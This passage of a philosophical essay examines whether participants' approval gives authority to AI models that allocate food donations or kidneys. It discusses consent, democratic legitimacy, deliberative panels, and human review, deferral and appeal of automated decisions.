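| Inspecting her model | Nothing more, but any later permission is better informed | The 15 who finished; two others probably saw an early version |
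| Choosing the model | Votes in her name, if she knows that this is what the choice is for | The 15 who finished |
| Approving its decisions on sample cases | Similar decisions, if she means to approve a policy and not just those samples | The 15 discussed samples, but their formal approval wasn't part of the process |
| Approving deployment without human review | Automatic decisions of the kind she was told about | Nobody, on the published account |

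The 15 people who chose a model came close to authorising it, though the question they answered was ambiguous. Lee and colleagues asked which model "best represented their thinking", which on its own is only about how well the model matched their views. But the paper also describes the participants as choosing the model for the final algorithm. By then they had spent several sessions with researchers who were openly building that algorithm, so they probably knew that the model they picked would be used to vote.

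The sessions were also a research study as well as a design process, so the researchers paid participants $10 an hour. People can complete a paid task without meaning to give anyone power. But participants said they felt responsible when they made choices and assigned scores, so they seem to have regarded the task as more than a survey. It is fair to conclude that the 15 authorised the charity to count their models' votes in a tool like the one they were helping to build. In the questions they describe, Lee and colleagues never asked for this permission outright or said how long it would last.

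Their agreement to the voting rule was weaker. Three participants struggled to think of an alternative to the Borda count, and R2 accepted it because "I don't know what the alternative way to do it would be". The charity could therefore say that he accepted the rule, but not that he preferred it. This doesn't make his agreement invalid, since most citizens have never compared voting rules either.

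The eight people who left early are hard to classify because they left at different stages. Five attended only the first session, in which they answered questions. R8, a food pantry director, also came to the second. The other two, R6 from an after-school programme and D6 from a school's dining service, attended the workshop, where the researchers explained the Borda rule and handed out a summary of the participants' models at that point. R6 and D6 therefore knew more than the other six about what the system would do. But they never told the researchers to use their models, and they could not have known what the final versions would be.

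Even if all eight participants knew they were helping to build an algorithm, their silence is weak evidence of consent, because they may not have thought about the project after leaving. The charity could reasonably use their answers as evidence of what donors or volunteers care about, but it would have needed their permission to describe their models' output as their votes. It could have asked for that permission by email.

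### From advice to automatic decisions

The 15 participants tried a tool that advises a dispatcher. In the final session, each of them used it as a dispatcher would, reviewing the recommended recipients and picking one. R5, who worked at a food pantry, and F1, one of the charity's staff, acknowledged that full automation could be more efficient, but this does not show that they agreed to it.

The participants approved a tool that advises, and that approval doesn't extend to letting it decide. A tool can rank recipients without choosing one, so automating the choice is neither necessary nor incidental to what they approved. Almost all of them were glad that a person would make the final choice, so the charity should expect that some would no longer agree if it removed the dispatcher, and an agent who expects this has to ask for permission again.

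In practice, a busy dispatcher may start choosing whichever recipient is at the top of the list. The system would then be nearly automatic even though the charity had changed nothing, and the participants would have lost the protection they valued. Whether their permission still applied would depend on how dispatchers used the tool, so the charity would need to record how often dispatchers departed from the first recommendation.

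The participants' approval helps to authorise the exclusion of every recipient below twelfth place, which the dispatcher's own authority doesn't fully cover. They saw the list of twelve and knew that the dispatcher would choose from it. But the list often left out the recipient that a stakeholder group had ranked first, and seven participants, though they accepted the tool in general, asked the designers to show those first choices as well.

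### What visitors to the Moral Machine knew

The people whose answers trained the driverless-car system did much less. The Moral Machine's home page described the site as a way to gather human views on moral decisions by machines such as self-driving cars. Visitors judged which of two outcomes was more acceptable and could then compare their answers with other people's. So they knew that the questions were about machines and that somebody was collecting their answers.

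The idea of using those answers to automate decisions came later, so visitors who had already contributed had no chance to accept or refuse it. On the ladder, they count as having answered a survey question.

People often say what should happen without taking responsibility for making it happen. A man who tells a pollster that the speed limit should be lower hasn't lowered it, even if the government later uses the poll to set a new limit. Similarly, a visitor who chose to spare the pedestrians may have been saying what a car should do without authorising any car to do it. Even explicit terms of use might not have secured that authorisation. Ajmani and colleagues, citing earlier work, doubt that such broad agreements can secure meaningful consent from people who contribute data online.

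Noothigattu and colleagues don't claim that the visitors authorised anything. They say researchers could collect an adequate dataset through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They also describe a system by Freedman and colleagues that used the answers of 289 such workers to help prioritise kidney patients when several ways of matching donors would save the same number of people. Workers who answer such questions can provide evidence of public opinion without authorising anything.

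### Authorising a model without endorsing its verdicts

The investor whose shares sold at $38 can say that the sale was hers and also a terrible mistake. A participant can take the same attitude to her model. Suppose a volunteer examines her model, understands that it can't distinguish an animal shelter from a soup kitchen, and tells the charity to use it for a year anyway. If it ranks the animal shelter first, she can't complain that the charity cast her vote without permission. She can still believe that the food should have gone to people, because she authorised a way of voting, not a belief about that donation.

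The charity could then truthfully say that a model she had authorised ranked the shelter first, but not that she thinks the shelter should have the food. Endorsement is an attitude to a particular verdict, and she hasn't considered this one. Hobbes's language makes authorisation and endorsement easy to confuse because his author "owns" what the actor does, but by owning an action he means being answerable for it.

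Participants who authorise a voting system also agree to let other people's models outvote their own. A donor can accept a system that gives donors 11% of the vote and still think the wrong recipient won, just as a citizen can accept an election and oppose the government it produces.

The pantry director whose own model ranked the shelter above his pantry can therefore disagree with the ranking without contradicting himself. He can say that he accepted the model because it was right about most cases he checked, but that it is wrong about this one. If the charity shows him the facts and he agrees that the shelter needed the bread more, he endorses the verdict. If he still disagrees, the charity can hold him to the procedure for that donation, and he can withdraw his model before the next one.

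## Can participants' approval bind people who never took part?

The pantry director can withdraw his model, but most people affected by the system's decisions never had one. Only eight people from the charity's hundreds of recipient organisations trained models, and none of the people who eat the food did. When the system sends a load of bread elsewhere, the manager of a pantry outside the study can ask why the approval of 23 strangers should bind her.

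People can hand over only rights they already have, so the participants' approval can bind outsiders only if the participants had some right to decide for them.

### What the participants had to pass on

At the food charity, the participants probably had no such right, and the charity didn't need them to have one. Shops give it food to pass on, and it may choose who gets that food, within the law and the donors' conditions. It could use a rota or let its director decide every case. A pantry that received nothing might fairly call this unwise or unkind, but it had no right to the food. If the charity adopts the voting system, the manager has to accept the result because the charity chose that method, just as she would have to accept a rota. The participants' judgments are advice to the charity, and their approval is some evidence that the advice is good.

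The charity's freedom has limits. If it handled nearly all the surplus food in a city, or paid its drivers with public money, the pantries that relied on it would have a stronger case for a say in its rules.

Ownership and good intentions aren't enough for a public body, which also needs a mandate from the people it has power over. A council that allocates public housing is distributing something that belongs to everyone, and a family it turns down may have nowhere else to go. In the United States, as Keswani and colleagues note, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network keeps the national registry for matching kidneys and designs the allocation policies. Congress provided for the network in a 1984 law that also made it a crime to buy or sell organs, so a patient who objects to the policy can't lawfully buy a kidney instead. Officials with this much power over people normally get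 their mandate through an elected legislature. A group of volunteers can't supply that mandate, because nobody has given them one.

### Survey workers and kidney patients

Research on kidney exchanges shows how much a few people's judgments could affect others they never met. In a kidney exchange, patients swap donors when their own willing donors are incompatible with them. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants, but sometimes several sets tie. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap with either of the others but not both, so one type B patient goes without a transplant, and which one depends on details of the software.

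Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried to break such ties on moral grounds. They asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to each name four characteristics that an allocation policy ought to consider and four it ought to ignore. The most popular characteristics to consider were age, health problems linked to behaviour, and general health. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably increased its lead. Another 289 workers then compared every pair of eight fictional patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk rarely or heavily before their diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. The workers received a dollar each and took seven minutes on average to make the 28 choices.

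Unlike the food charity's designers, Freedman and colleagues did not fit a model to each person. They gave each type of patient one score, $p$, for the whole group, and assumed that the probability of a worker choosing patient $i$ over patient $j$ is

$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

A healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and a 70-year-old who was otherwise the same scored 0.07. The model therefore predicts that workers would choose the younger patient about 93% of the time. The new algorithm still maximizes the number of transplants and uses the scores only to break ties.

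Freedman and colleagues ran 20 simulations of five years each. About 62% of patients found a match with or without the scores. The eight types of patient did about equally well without the scores, but with them the workers' favourite type found a match nearly twice as often as their least favourite, a 70-year-old who had drunk heavily and had had cancer. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has type O blood or the donor has type AB. The results barely changed when the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, so the effect came from how the workers ranked the patients.

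A tie-breaking rule could keep a 70-year-old with type O blood on dialysis for extra years. The ordinary algorithm would pass her over by an accident of programming, while the new one would do so because strangers thought a younger person should come first. Their view may be defensible, but nobody gave them the right to apply it to her. Even if all 289 participants had inspected and approved the final scores, they would still have had no standing to decide her case.

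Freedman and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, advise against using its weights in a real exchange, and say that patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff would need to take part. They also admit that the right mix of people is unclear, since medical training doesn't seem to help much in judging how much weight to give to a patient's having small children.

Existing exchanges also face the moral question. According to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set the weights in an ad hoc and opaque way, and a committee could at least learn from a survey what other people think. If a committee with a proper mandate considered the workers' ranking, heard objections and adopted the ranking, the resulting policy could have authority. That authority would come from the committee's mandate, and the survey would be part of the evidence the committee considered.

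### An equal say

If a public body wanted its decisions to rest on the judgments of everyone affected, most theories of democracy would require it to do more than match their preferences.

The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that democracy's authority depends on what he calls public equality. People disagree about justice and tend to judge it from their own positions, so nobody can expect everyone else to accept one person's view as neutral. IPSP (2025), a draft chapter by the International Panel on Social Progress, explains that people must be able to see that they are treated as equals despite these disagreements. In Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, a democratic assembly achieves this by giving each person an equal say. *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* (Viehoff 2014) defends the related claim that people who disobey a law made this way fail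 to respect their fellow citizens' equality.

This argument explains why a vote can bind someone who lost, but it applies to her because she had a vote, and the manager of the pantry outside the study had none. Even the votes cast by the participants' own models were unequal.

A defender could reply that equal votes are the wrong standard for a food charity. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argue that people should have power in proportion to their stake in a decision. Their principle allows unequal weights, but it would give a large share of the power to the people who eat the food. The participants instead based the weights on each group's role in the operation.

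Christiano's principle also limits what a vote can do. He argues that public equality supports basic liberal rights and an economic minimum as well as democracy, so a majority has no authority to take them away. A survey that put patients of one race last would not gain authority by recruiting more respondents. (Most of the people whom Freedman and colleagues asked thought race was an unacceptable criterion.)

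People can influence a decision without having a say in it. *On Having an Equal Say* gives the example of an expert witness whose testimony decides a trial in practice. The jurors still make the verdict, because only they have the recognised power to do so. The survey workers' answers were like testimony, except that the simulated exchange had no jury to weigh them. At the food charity, the closest equivalent to a jury is the dispatcher who chooses from the list.

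### Hierarchy and reasons

Niko Kolodny bases democracy on relations of equality, in which nobody ranks above anyone else. In *Rule Over None* (2014), he distinguishes having influence over a decision from getting the decision one would have chosen. A subject whose king happens to share all her opinions gets the laws she wants, but she has no influence over them and still ranks below him. Even the most accurate model possible would leave a patient in the same position if she had no influence over its use.

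The charity is easier to defend under Kolodny's theory than under Christiano's. Kolodny finds unequal power less troubling when it covers a small part of people's lives, when they can escape it, or when they control it together as equals at a higher level. A pantry with other suppliers, in a city whose elected government can regulate charities, isn't obviously anyone's inferior. A family that depends on the pantry has fewer alternatives, and a patient who needs a kidney has hardly any.

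In *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy* (1989), Joshua Cohen ties democratic legitimacy to what equals could agree on through free and reasoned discussion. Jürgen Habermas, in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), asks whether everyone who might be affected by a norm could agree to it in a rational discussion. Both tests concern what people *could* accept, but an official can't apply them alone, because people discover which reasons others can accept by offering them and hearing objections. The charity's participants explained their choices to researchers, but the pantry's clients had no chance to object.

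Some parts of an allocation don't call for a vote. Blood tests show which kidneys a patient can receive, and a majority that disagreed would be wrong. *Democratic Obligations and Technological Threats to Legitimacy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) discusses the philosopher Fabienne Peter's proposal that a legitimate decision follows the right answer where people can establish it, and otherwise settles fairly between their conflicting claims. Whether a 30-year-old should come before a 70-year-old seems to be a question of conflicting claims, and Freedman and colleagues gave the workers questions of this kind. Rubel and colleagues broadly accept Peter's approach but warn that balancing people's wishes isn't enough to make a decision legitimate, since a popular policy can be too harmful to justify.

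### A panel that stands for the public

A public body could answer some of these objections by replacing volunteers with a random sample of citizens. The political scientist James Fishkin has long promoted a method called Deliberative Polling. Organisers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced information, bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Fishkin argues that the second survey shows what the whole public would think if it could consider the issue under good conditions.

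Discussion can change people's views substantially. Fishkin (2020), in *Cristina Lafont's Challenge to Deliberative Minipublics*, describes a 2011 poll on whether Japan should move from its pay-as-you-go state pension to individual invested funds. Support for individual funds fell from 69% before the discussions to 29% afterwards. Once participants understood that they would carry the investment risk themselves, more of them favoured raising the consumption tax to support the existing system.

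In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, the philosopher Cristina Lafont (2017) argues that such panels can be useful but should not have the power to decide. Their supporters say that deliberation filters out uninformed opinions and that random selection makes the panel resemble the public. Lafont argues that neither quality justifies giving the panel power. If the goal is good decisions, a panel of experts, or one that includes well-informed foreigners, might do better than one that resembles the public. It would also be hard to explain why ordinary citizens, whose opinions nobody filters, should vote in elections.

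If the panel's claim is instead that its members are like everyone else, deliberation weakens that claim. Someone in Japan who supported private funds but wasn't on the panel agreed with most of its members on the first day but not on the last. She can't know whether deliberating would have changed her mind. Lafont objects that giving the panel power requires citizens like her to defer blindly to people they may disagree with. *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (Lafont, 2020) distinguishes political, reflective and informational kinds of blind deference. The political kind matters most here because citizens have no control over the panel and can't vote out its members as they can members of parliament.

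Fishkin replies that the deference need not be blind. A well-run panel has identifiable reasons for changing its mind, and in Japan anyone could consider the argument about risk. He adds that a government has to decide somehow, and asks whether it should follow the public's first impressions or its considered judgment. If a jury voted before and after a trial, nobody would want the judge to use the first vote.

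One could also reply to Lafont that all citizens defer to somebody, since nobody can study every law. A person who judges for herself whom to trust, and on which subjects, isn't deferring blindly. This reply works well for a panel whose advice she can ignore, but less well for one whose decisions she has to obey.

Fishkin accepts that a panel leaves most people out and calls it a second-best solution. His preferred reform includes Deliberation Day, an idea he developed with Bruce Ackerman. The state would declare a national holiday and pay everyone to take part in local discussions. He also argues that Lafont's alternative, which relies on citizens' ability to bring legal challenges, would involve very few people in practice.

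Fishkin is persuasive about which opinions a government should listen to, but his Japanese example doesn't show that a panel should rule. As he tells it, the panel reached a conclusion and the government, which knew the results, followed the same logic. The government kept the power to decide, and voters could hold it responsible.

### A prediction of what the panel would say

A fitted model would be one step further from the public than a panel is. A panel's judgment is evidence of what citizens would think if they had deliberated, and a model trained on that judgment predicts what the panel would say about a case the panel never discussed. Suppose the panel agrees with the informed public on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and the model correctly predicts the panel on 85%. If the errors are independent, the model will give the informed public's answer about 78% of the time.

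Fishkin's defence against the charge of blindness was convincing because outsiders can examine the panel's reasons. When a model decides a new case, no panel has discussed it, so outsiders can examine only the reasons people gave for other cases. Better predictions would not provide the missing reasons.

The model would also not reflect what the panel might have learned. Before the discussions in Japan, even a perfect model of the participants would have predicted majority support for private pension funds. To predict their later view, it would have needed to predict their response to the argument about risk. A model fitted after the discussions would do better on pensions, but in new cases it would still predict the panel's first impressions, even where hearing the evidence would have changed members' minds.

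The charity's system lacks even the panel's advantages because its participants volunteered. Choosing them at random would make them more representative of Pittsburgh, but the manager of the pantry outside the study would still have to defer to a prediction about people she can't remove.

### Acceptance by people who lost

Designers often respond to such doubts by showing that people accept their systems. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who lost a vote to accept the result. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could increase this willingness.

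The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and assigned them to have an interview, explore a display, both or neither. About half had the interview, a 45-minute spoken conversation with an AI system about their lives and opinions. Everyone later voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. About half explored the display, which showed interviewees along a scale of predicted support for the proposal. They could click on a person to read interview excerpts and hear the person's voice.

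The researchers then told every participant that the group had decided against his or her view. They had fixed these results in advance and chosen which interviewees to display so that average support matched the announced decision. This let them study people on the losing side without waiting for real decisions to go against them.

| Measure | Effect of the display, in standard deviations | 90% confidence interval |
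|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that one's input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

These are the effects on people who were not interviewed. The first two are fairly large, while the last two are smaller and less certain (p = .06 for both), so the display increased trust more than it increased people's readiness to go along with the decision. The interview made people feel more heard but had no clear effect on most other measures. It also seems to have weakened the display's effect on trust, which was only about 0.18 among interviewees. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested and reacted worse when they lost.

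The experiment gives designers good reason to show people on the losing side who disagreed with them and why. It can't establish whether a decision is legitimate, because trust rose even though nobody's vote had affected the result. Although the result was not genuine, one participant who wondered whether the percentages on the display were real decided that they were after hearing a genuine recording of themselves among the profiles.

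Rubel and colleagues also distinguish accepted power from justified power. They cite Philip Pettit's "tough luck" test, under which people should be able to regard an unwelcome decision as mere bad luck. Pettit holds that people have good reason to think this only if they share control of the government equally. Many of the experiment's participants may have wrongly thought that they had simply been outvoted.

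Acceptance still matters in practice. A housing policy can't house people fairly if tenants refuse to follow it, and complaints can reveal faults. Several participants who had not seen the display asked for vote counts and reasons, which any voter could reasonably want. But everyone in the experiment had voted, so its results are weak evidence of how a pantry client would react to a decision she had no part in. Even if she accepted it gladly, that would not show that the participants had a right to decide for her.

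### What participatory projects have put up for decision

Projects described as participatory have usually given people less power than the word suggests. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 of their authors. Every project let people influence the user interface. Only eight let them help shape the system's scope and purpose, and eight let them influence matters such as the type of model, its features or its objective. No project let them reject AI as the solution. In 74 of the 80, the project's leaders chose who took part, and only 18 consulted the same people more than once.

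The review is three years old and covers only published research, so it doesn't describe current practice in companies or governments. The food charity's project was unusually generous by the review's standards, giving participants several sessions and a choice between models. But they still worked on a system whose basic form the researchers had settled. A researcher on a resource allocation project (possibly this one, since the interviews are anonymous) told Delgado and colleagues that the team had started with the people it could easily reach and left out those it most wanted to benefit.

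Newer frameworks are meant to specify how much power people actually receive. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "Democracy Levels", modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. The table applies these levels to a food charity, on the generous assumption that a vote by models counts as a democratic process.

| Level | Power of the democratic process | What it might mean for a food charity |
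|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The director writes the allocation rules |
| 1 | Informs the decision | The models' ranking advises a dispatcher |
| 2 | Specifies a decision that takes effect unless someone vetoes it by a set procedure | The top recipient gets the food unless the dispatcher has a listed reason to object |
| 3 | Makes binding decisions | The top recipient gets the food, with no veto |
| 4 | Starts automatically under agreed conditions | The charity must hold a new vote whenever a new type of recipient joins |
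| 5 | Governs its own rules | The people affected decide when models vote and whose models count |

The tool that participants tried is at level 1, and fully automatic allocation would be at level 3. Moving up a level gives the process more power without making it more representative. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess whether participants are representative and informed, whether they deliberate, and whether outsiders can understand the process. They warn that moving up a level can be risky if the process falls short on these criteria. Level 3 would be worse than level 1 for the manager of the excluded pantry, because she would no longer have a dispatcher to explain her case to.

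In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) draw on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, to look for every point in an AI system's development where a group could make a choice. The first is whether to build the system at all, a decision that none of the 80 projects had offered. The researchers count everyone affected as a stakeholder, often including the general public, and accept that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others'. They want those weights set democratically too, perhaps by a deliberative council with expert advisers.

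By this standard, the charity was right to ask participants how much weight each group should have. But the participants included no clients and could hardly speak for them.

The proposal also raises an old problem for democratic theory. If a council must decide democratically who gets a vote, someone first has to decide who sits on the council, and so on without end. In practice, existing law stops the regress. An official who allocates kidneys can cite a statute and the elections that produced the legislature, even if both were imperfect, and a charity can cite the rules that let its board decide what to do with donated food. The participants can cite only an email inviting them to help, and the manager of the excluded pantry never agreed to be governed by the people who answered it.

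## What would give decisions on new cases authority?

A manager who never agreed to be governed by a model of other people's judgments has little reason to accept its verdict merely because it predicts those judgments well. The charity could give her better reasons by changing the practices around the model, without improving the model itself. Elections, contracts and public offices already use most of these practices, and recent machine learning research provides some of the technical methods.

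### Showing people the strange cases first

The 15 participants who chose between two models compared them on test pairs that probably looked much like the training pairs. A designer could also invent cases where a model might fail, such as a recipient three times larger than any in the data, or an animal shelter with the same eight values as a soup kitchen. The participant would say what she would do before seeing what the model does. If she disagrees, she could reject the model, cap one of its weights, or approve it except for cases of that kind.

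If she approves the model after seeing these cases, her permission is clearer, because she knows how far it reaches.

The kidney interviews suggest one way to construct such cases. Keswani and colleagues asked people which features of a patient mattered to them, picked two, and described two otherwise identical patients who each had the advantage on a different one. A charity could also ask participants what they would want to know beyond the eight factors, and build cases from the answers.

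Software can help choose questions, though not questions of this sort. In active learning, a program picks the next comparison that should reveal most about a person's views, for example the pair whose ranking is least certain under its current model. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, tested this on simulated people. It could beat random questions when views were fairly stable, answers weren't too noisy and the model had roughly the right form. The gain largely disappeared when the simulated person followed a very different kind of rule from the one the model assumed. Active learning can therefore refine the weights on eight factors, but a person still has to think of cases like the animal shelter. That takes interview time, and the list of unusual cases will never be complete.

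### Declining to decide

A fitted model always picks a recipient, so designers have to add a rule for when it shouldn't. They would still need one if they replaced the weighted sum with a language model. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models tend to rely on hidden assumptions, such as alphabetical order, when the stated preferences don't settle a question, and that offering them an "uncertain" option fixes this only in some settings. *Who Gets the Kidney?* reports that human respondents expressed indecision more often than any of the language models tested, and suggests that indecision may be a sign that a case needs more thought. A charity could let participants answer "I can't decide" and treat that answer as a reason not to let the models decide similar cases.

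One rule is to decide only cases within the range that people have already judged. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2025) treat each past case as a point in space and draw the smallest convex boundary (one without dents) around all the cases that received the same answer. If a new case falls inside a boundary, their program gives that answer. Otherwise it asks an expert. They prove that the program never errs if the true region for each answer is also convex and the expert is always right.

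Neither condition suits moral judgments well. Suppose a participant favours medium-sized organisations, as several at the charity did. She compares recipients of different sizes with the same rival, and turns down one with 100 clients and another with 900. The program would infer, without referring the case to her, that she would also turn down one with 500, the size she likes best. The rule is also slow to become useful when there are many factors. In eight dimensions, a boundary encloses nothing until it has at least nine cases. It would still enclose very little after the 50 or so answers of a first session, so the program would initially refer nearly every case. Réveillard and colleagues offer a version that guesses more often but makes some mistakes.

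They also describe an older rule, from 1994, that refers a new case to a person whenever two models consistent with every past answer would decide it differently. In the earlier example, the person would choose between recipients X and Y, because model A favours X and model B favours Y. Otherwise, the choice would depend on the software's default settings. But if the designers consider only straight lines, they never consider model B, and nobody notices the disagreement.

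### What referral costs

Suppose the charity has 100 donations in a day and refers 5 of them, each to 5 of the 15 participants who finished the study. They have to give 25 answers between them, or about 1.7 each. With $D$ donations, a referral rate $r$, $k$ people per referred case and $n$ participants, the daily number of questions per person is

$$q = \frac{D \times r \times k}{n}$$

so the burden grows in proportion to the referral rate.

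| Donations referred (of 100) | Answers needed | Questions per person per day | Questions per person in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 1.7 | 50 |
| 10 | 50 | 3.3 | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 6.7 | 200 |
| 50 | 250 | 16.7 | 500 |
| 100 | 500 | 33.3 | 1,000 |

Even at the lowest rate, each person would answer about as many questions every month as in a whole training session. The table also assumes that everyone replies. If half the requests go unanswered, the charity has to send twice as many, and because food spoils, it needs a fallback for when too few people reply in time. The larger study of changing moral judgments suggests that many would stop answering. Keswani and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, yet only 132 of the 1,227 who passed the attention checks completed all five sessions.

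A panel of five will also sometimes disagree with the full group. If the 15 participants would split 9 to 6 between two recipients and their votes counted equally, a random panel of five would side with the majority only about 71% of the time. A panel is therefore a poor way to find out what the group thinks about a close case, and accurate models might do better. The advantage of a panel is that people who know the facts make the decision, so they can give their reasons and answer for the result.

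An official such as a dispatcher could decide the referred cases instead. She can reply within minutes, call the pantry and explain her decision to whoever loses. The participants would have less work, but they would no longer be making the decision.

### Cases that look ordinary

No rule based on the eight factors is likely to refer the pantry that reopened after repairs, because its figures look ordinary and models that use the same factors may all give the same result for it.

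The same problem occurs in image recognition. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined programs meant to detect images that differ in kind from a model's training images. They trained a model to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. A standard detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images, scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, so it hadn't learned them. Detection would be harder in the charity's case, because its data contain no information about the repairs, whereas the images did show the dogs.

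Suppose the right decision on 3 of each day's 100 donations depends on a fact that nobody recorded and that is unrelated to the recorded values. A rule that refers 5% of donations to the participants has a 5% chance of referring each of these. In a week the charity would catch about one such case and miss about 20. Raising the rate to 20% would quadruple the participants' work and still miss four out of five.

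It is much easier to let people who know the missing fact report it. A driver could flag a closed building, and a recipient's record could include the question "Has anything changed that we should know about?" These reports would trigger a referral regardless of the model's confidence, but they depend on someone noticing the problem and taking the trouble to report it.

### Whether the stakes justify asking

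At a rate of 5%, referral brings back only a twentieth of the work the models were meant to save. A defender of automation could object to this extra work, but whether it is worthwhile depends on how serious a mistake would be.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, make this trade-off exact for language models that can pass questions to a limited pool of experts. Let $h$ be the probability that the model is right, $c_e$ the cost of a wrong answer, and $M$ the cost of referring one more case, including the delay it causes to everything behind it in the queue. The best policy is to refer a case when

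$$h < 1 - \frac{M}{c_e}$$

If a mistake is ten times as bad as a referral, the system should refer whenever the model is less than 90% likely to be right. If a backlog makes referral twice as bad, the threshold falls to 80%. If a mistake is a thousand times as bad as a referral, as it might be with a kidney, the threshold is 99.9%. Somebody has to make the moral judgment of how bad a mistake is before the formula can be used.

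Saketos and colleagues assume that the experts are always right. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses a more general rule, which refers a case when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the penalty for asking. Suppose a model gives a participant's usual answer to a difficult pair 84% of the time, and she gives it herself 86% of the time. Asking her improves accuracy by only two percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a mistake is more than 50 times as bad as a referral. If she were infallible, the threshold would be just over six times. A designer who cares only about accuracy would therefore seldom refer the cases on which people waver, but one who wants the participants to make the hard decisions themselves would refer them anyway.

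How often a kind of decision is made matters too. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, argues that nobody can justify a computation to the people it affects if nobody can retrace it, so designers of online deliberation platforms should generally prefer simpler algorithms to deep learning, even when deep learning performs better. Grossi allows an exception where legitimacy is less pressing, as in "high-frequency, low-stakes decisions". The exception applies here only by analogy, because the paper sets decision-making aside and the charity's weighted sums aren't opaque. But if people can accept less explanation for a routine matter, perhaps they can also accept less participation. Grossi is more wary of predicting participants' missing opinions, because this attributes views to people who did not explicitly agree to them.

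The analogy is reasonable for a single load of bread. Convening five people to choose between two similar pantries would waste everyone's time. But ties in a kidney exchange are rare enough, and the stakes high enough, for a committee to look at each one.

But small decisions add up if they repeat the same error. With 100 donations a day and 380 eligible recipients, the average organisation would receive about 96 loads a year. A pantry that the models consistently underrate might receive only half that, losing 48 loads, or nearly 2,900 meals. The charity can let the models allocate individual loads and still treat the yearly totals as a high-stakes decision, with people reviewing how much each organisation received.

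### Approving samples, expiry and withdrawal

Participants could also review their models' votes afterward. Each month, the charity would show a participant a random sample of donations and ask for her choice on each before revealing how her model voted. If she endorses all 30 votes in her sample, she can be about 95% confident that she would reject fewer than 10% of the rest. That could still be nearly 300 votes if her model voted on 3,000 donations. She has ratified only the 30 votes she saw, because a person can ratify only what she knows about. But the sample is evidence about the others, and it puts her in a good position to extend her permission for the model to vote for another month.

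Random samples also correct a weakness of referral. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that gets feedback only on the cases it refers never finds out whether it was right about the others, so early luck can make it overconfident and lead it to stop referring cases. They propose assuming the worst about any type of case until there is enough evidence. A monthly random sample would supply some of that evidence and add about one question per person per day.

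Putting an expiry date on permission to use a model deals with models that have gone out of date. In their study of changing judgments, Keswani and colleagues classed 153 of the 404 participants they analysed as having models that tended to become less accurate over time, even though the study lasted at most two weeks. They expect larger changes over longer periods. A charity might let permission lapse after six months and ask for fresh comparisons before renewing it. It could also repeat a few old questions every month to find out whose model should expire sooner.

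Expiry also means that a person's model is removed if they do nothing. At the charity, eight people left and their models stayed in the vote. With an expiry date, those models would have been removed unless their owners had acted to keep them.

The charity can easily remove a person's model because each person has a separate one, and it can leave that model's points out of the Borda count. Removal would be harder in the driverless-car system, where the designers merged 1.3 million models and one person's departure would make no noticeable difference. Even at the charity, a withdrawal changes how voting power is divided. If the four donors who never chose a model had dropped out and the donors' 11% had passed to the other two, each would have held 5.5% of the vote instead of 1.8%. The charity could instead let the missing share lapse, which would leave donors as a group with less say. Participants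 should know which rule the charity will follow before they approve the weights.

### Objections from the people affected

None of this helps the manager of the pantry outside the study, who has no model to inspect or withdraw. She needs a way to appeal to someone who can change the outcome. The bread will be gone before anyone hears her case, so a successful appeal would have to correct her pantry's record or move the pantry up the list for the next donation. The linear model makes it easy to tell her how much each factor counted. The official who hears the appeal must be able to add a fact the models lack, and must listen if she thinks poverty should count for more. But appeals take staff time and favour people who are good at complaining.

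An appeal concerns one decision, so it can miss faults that appear only across many. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) proposes a way to find them. Anyone affected by a deployed AI system could report a bad experience. An administrator, such as the developer, an organisation that uses the system or an outside body, would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerged.

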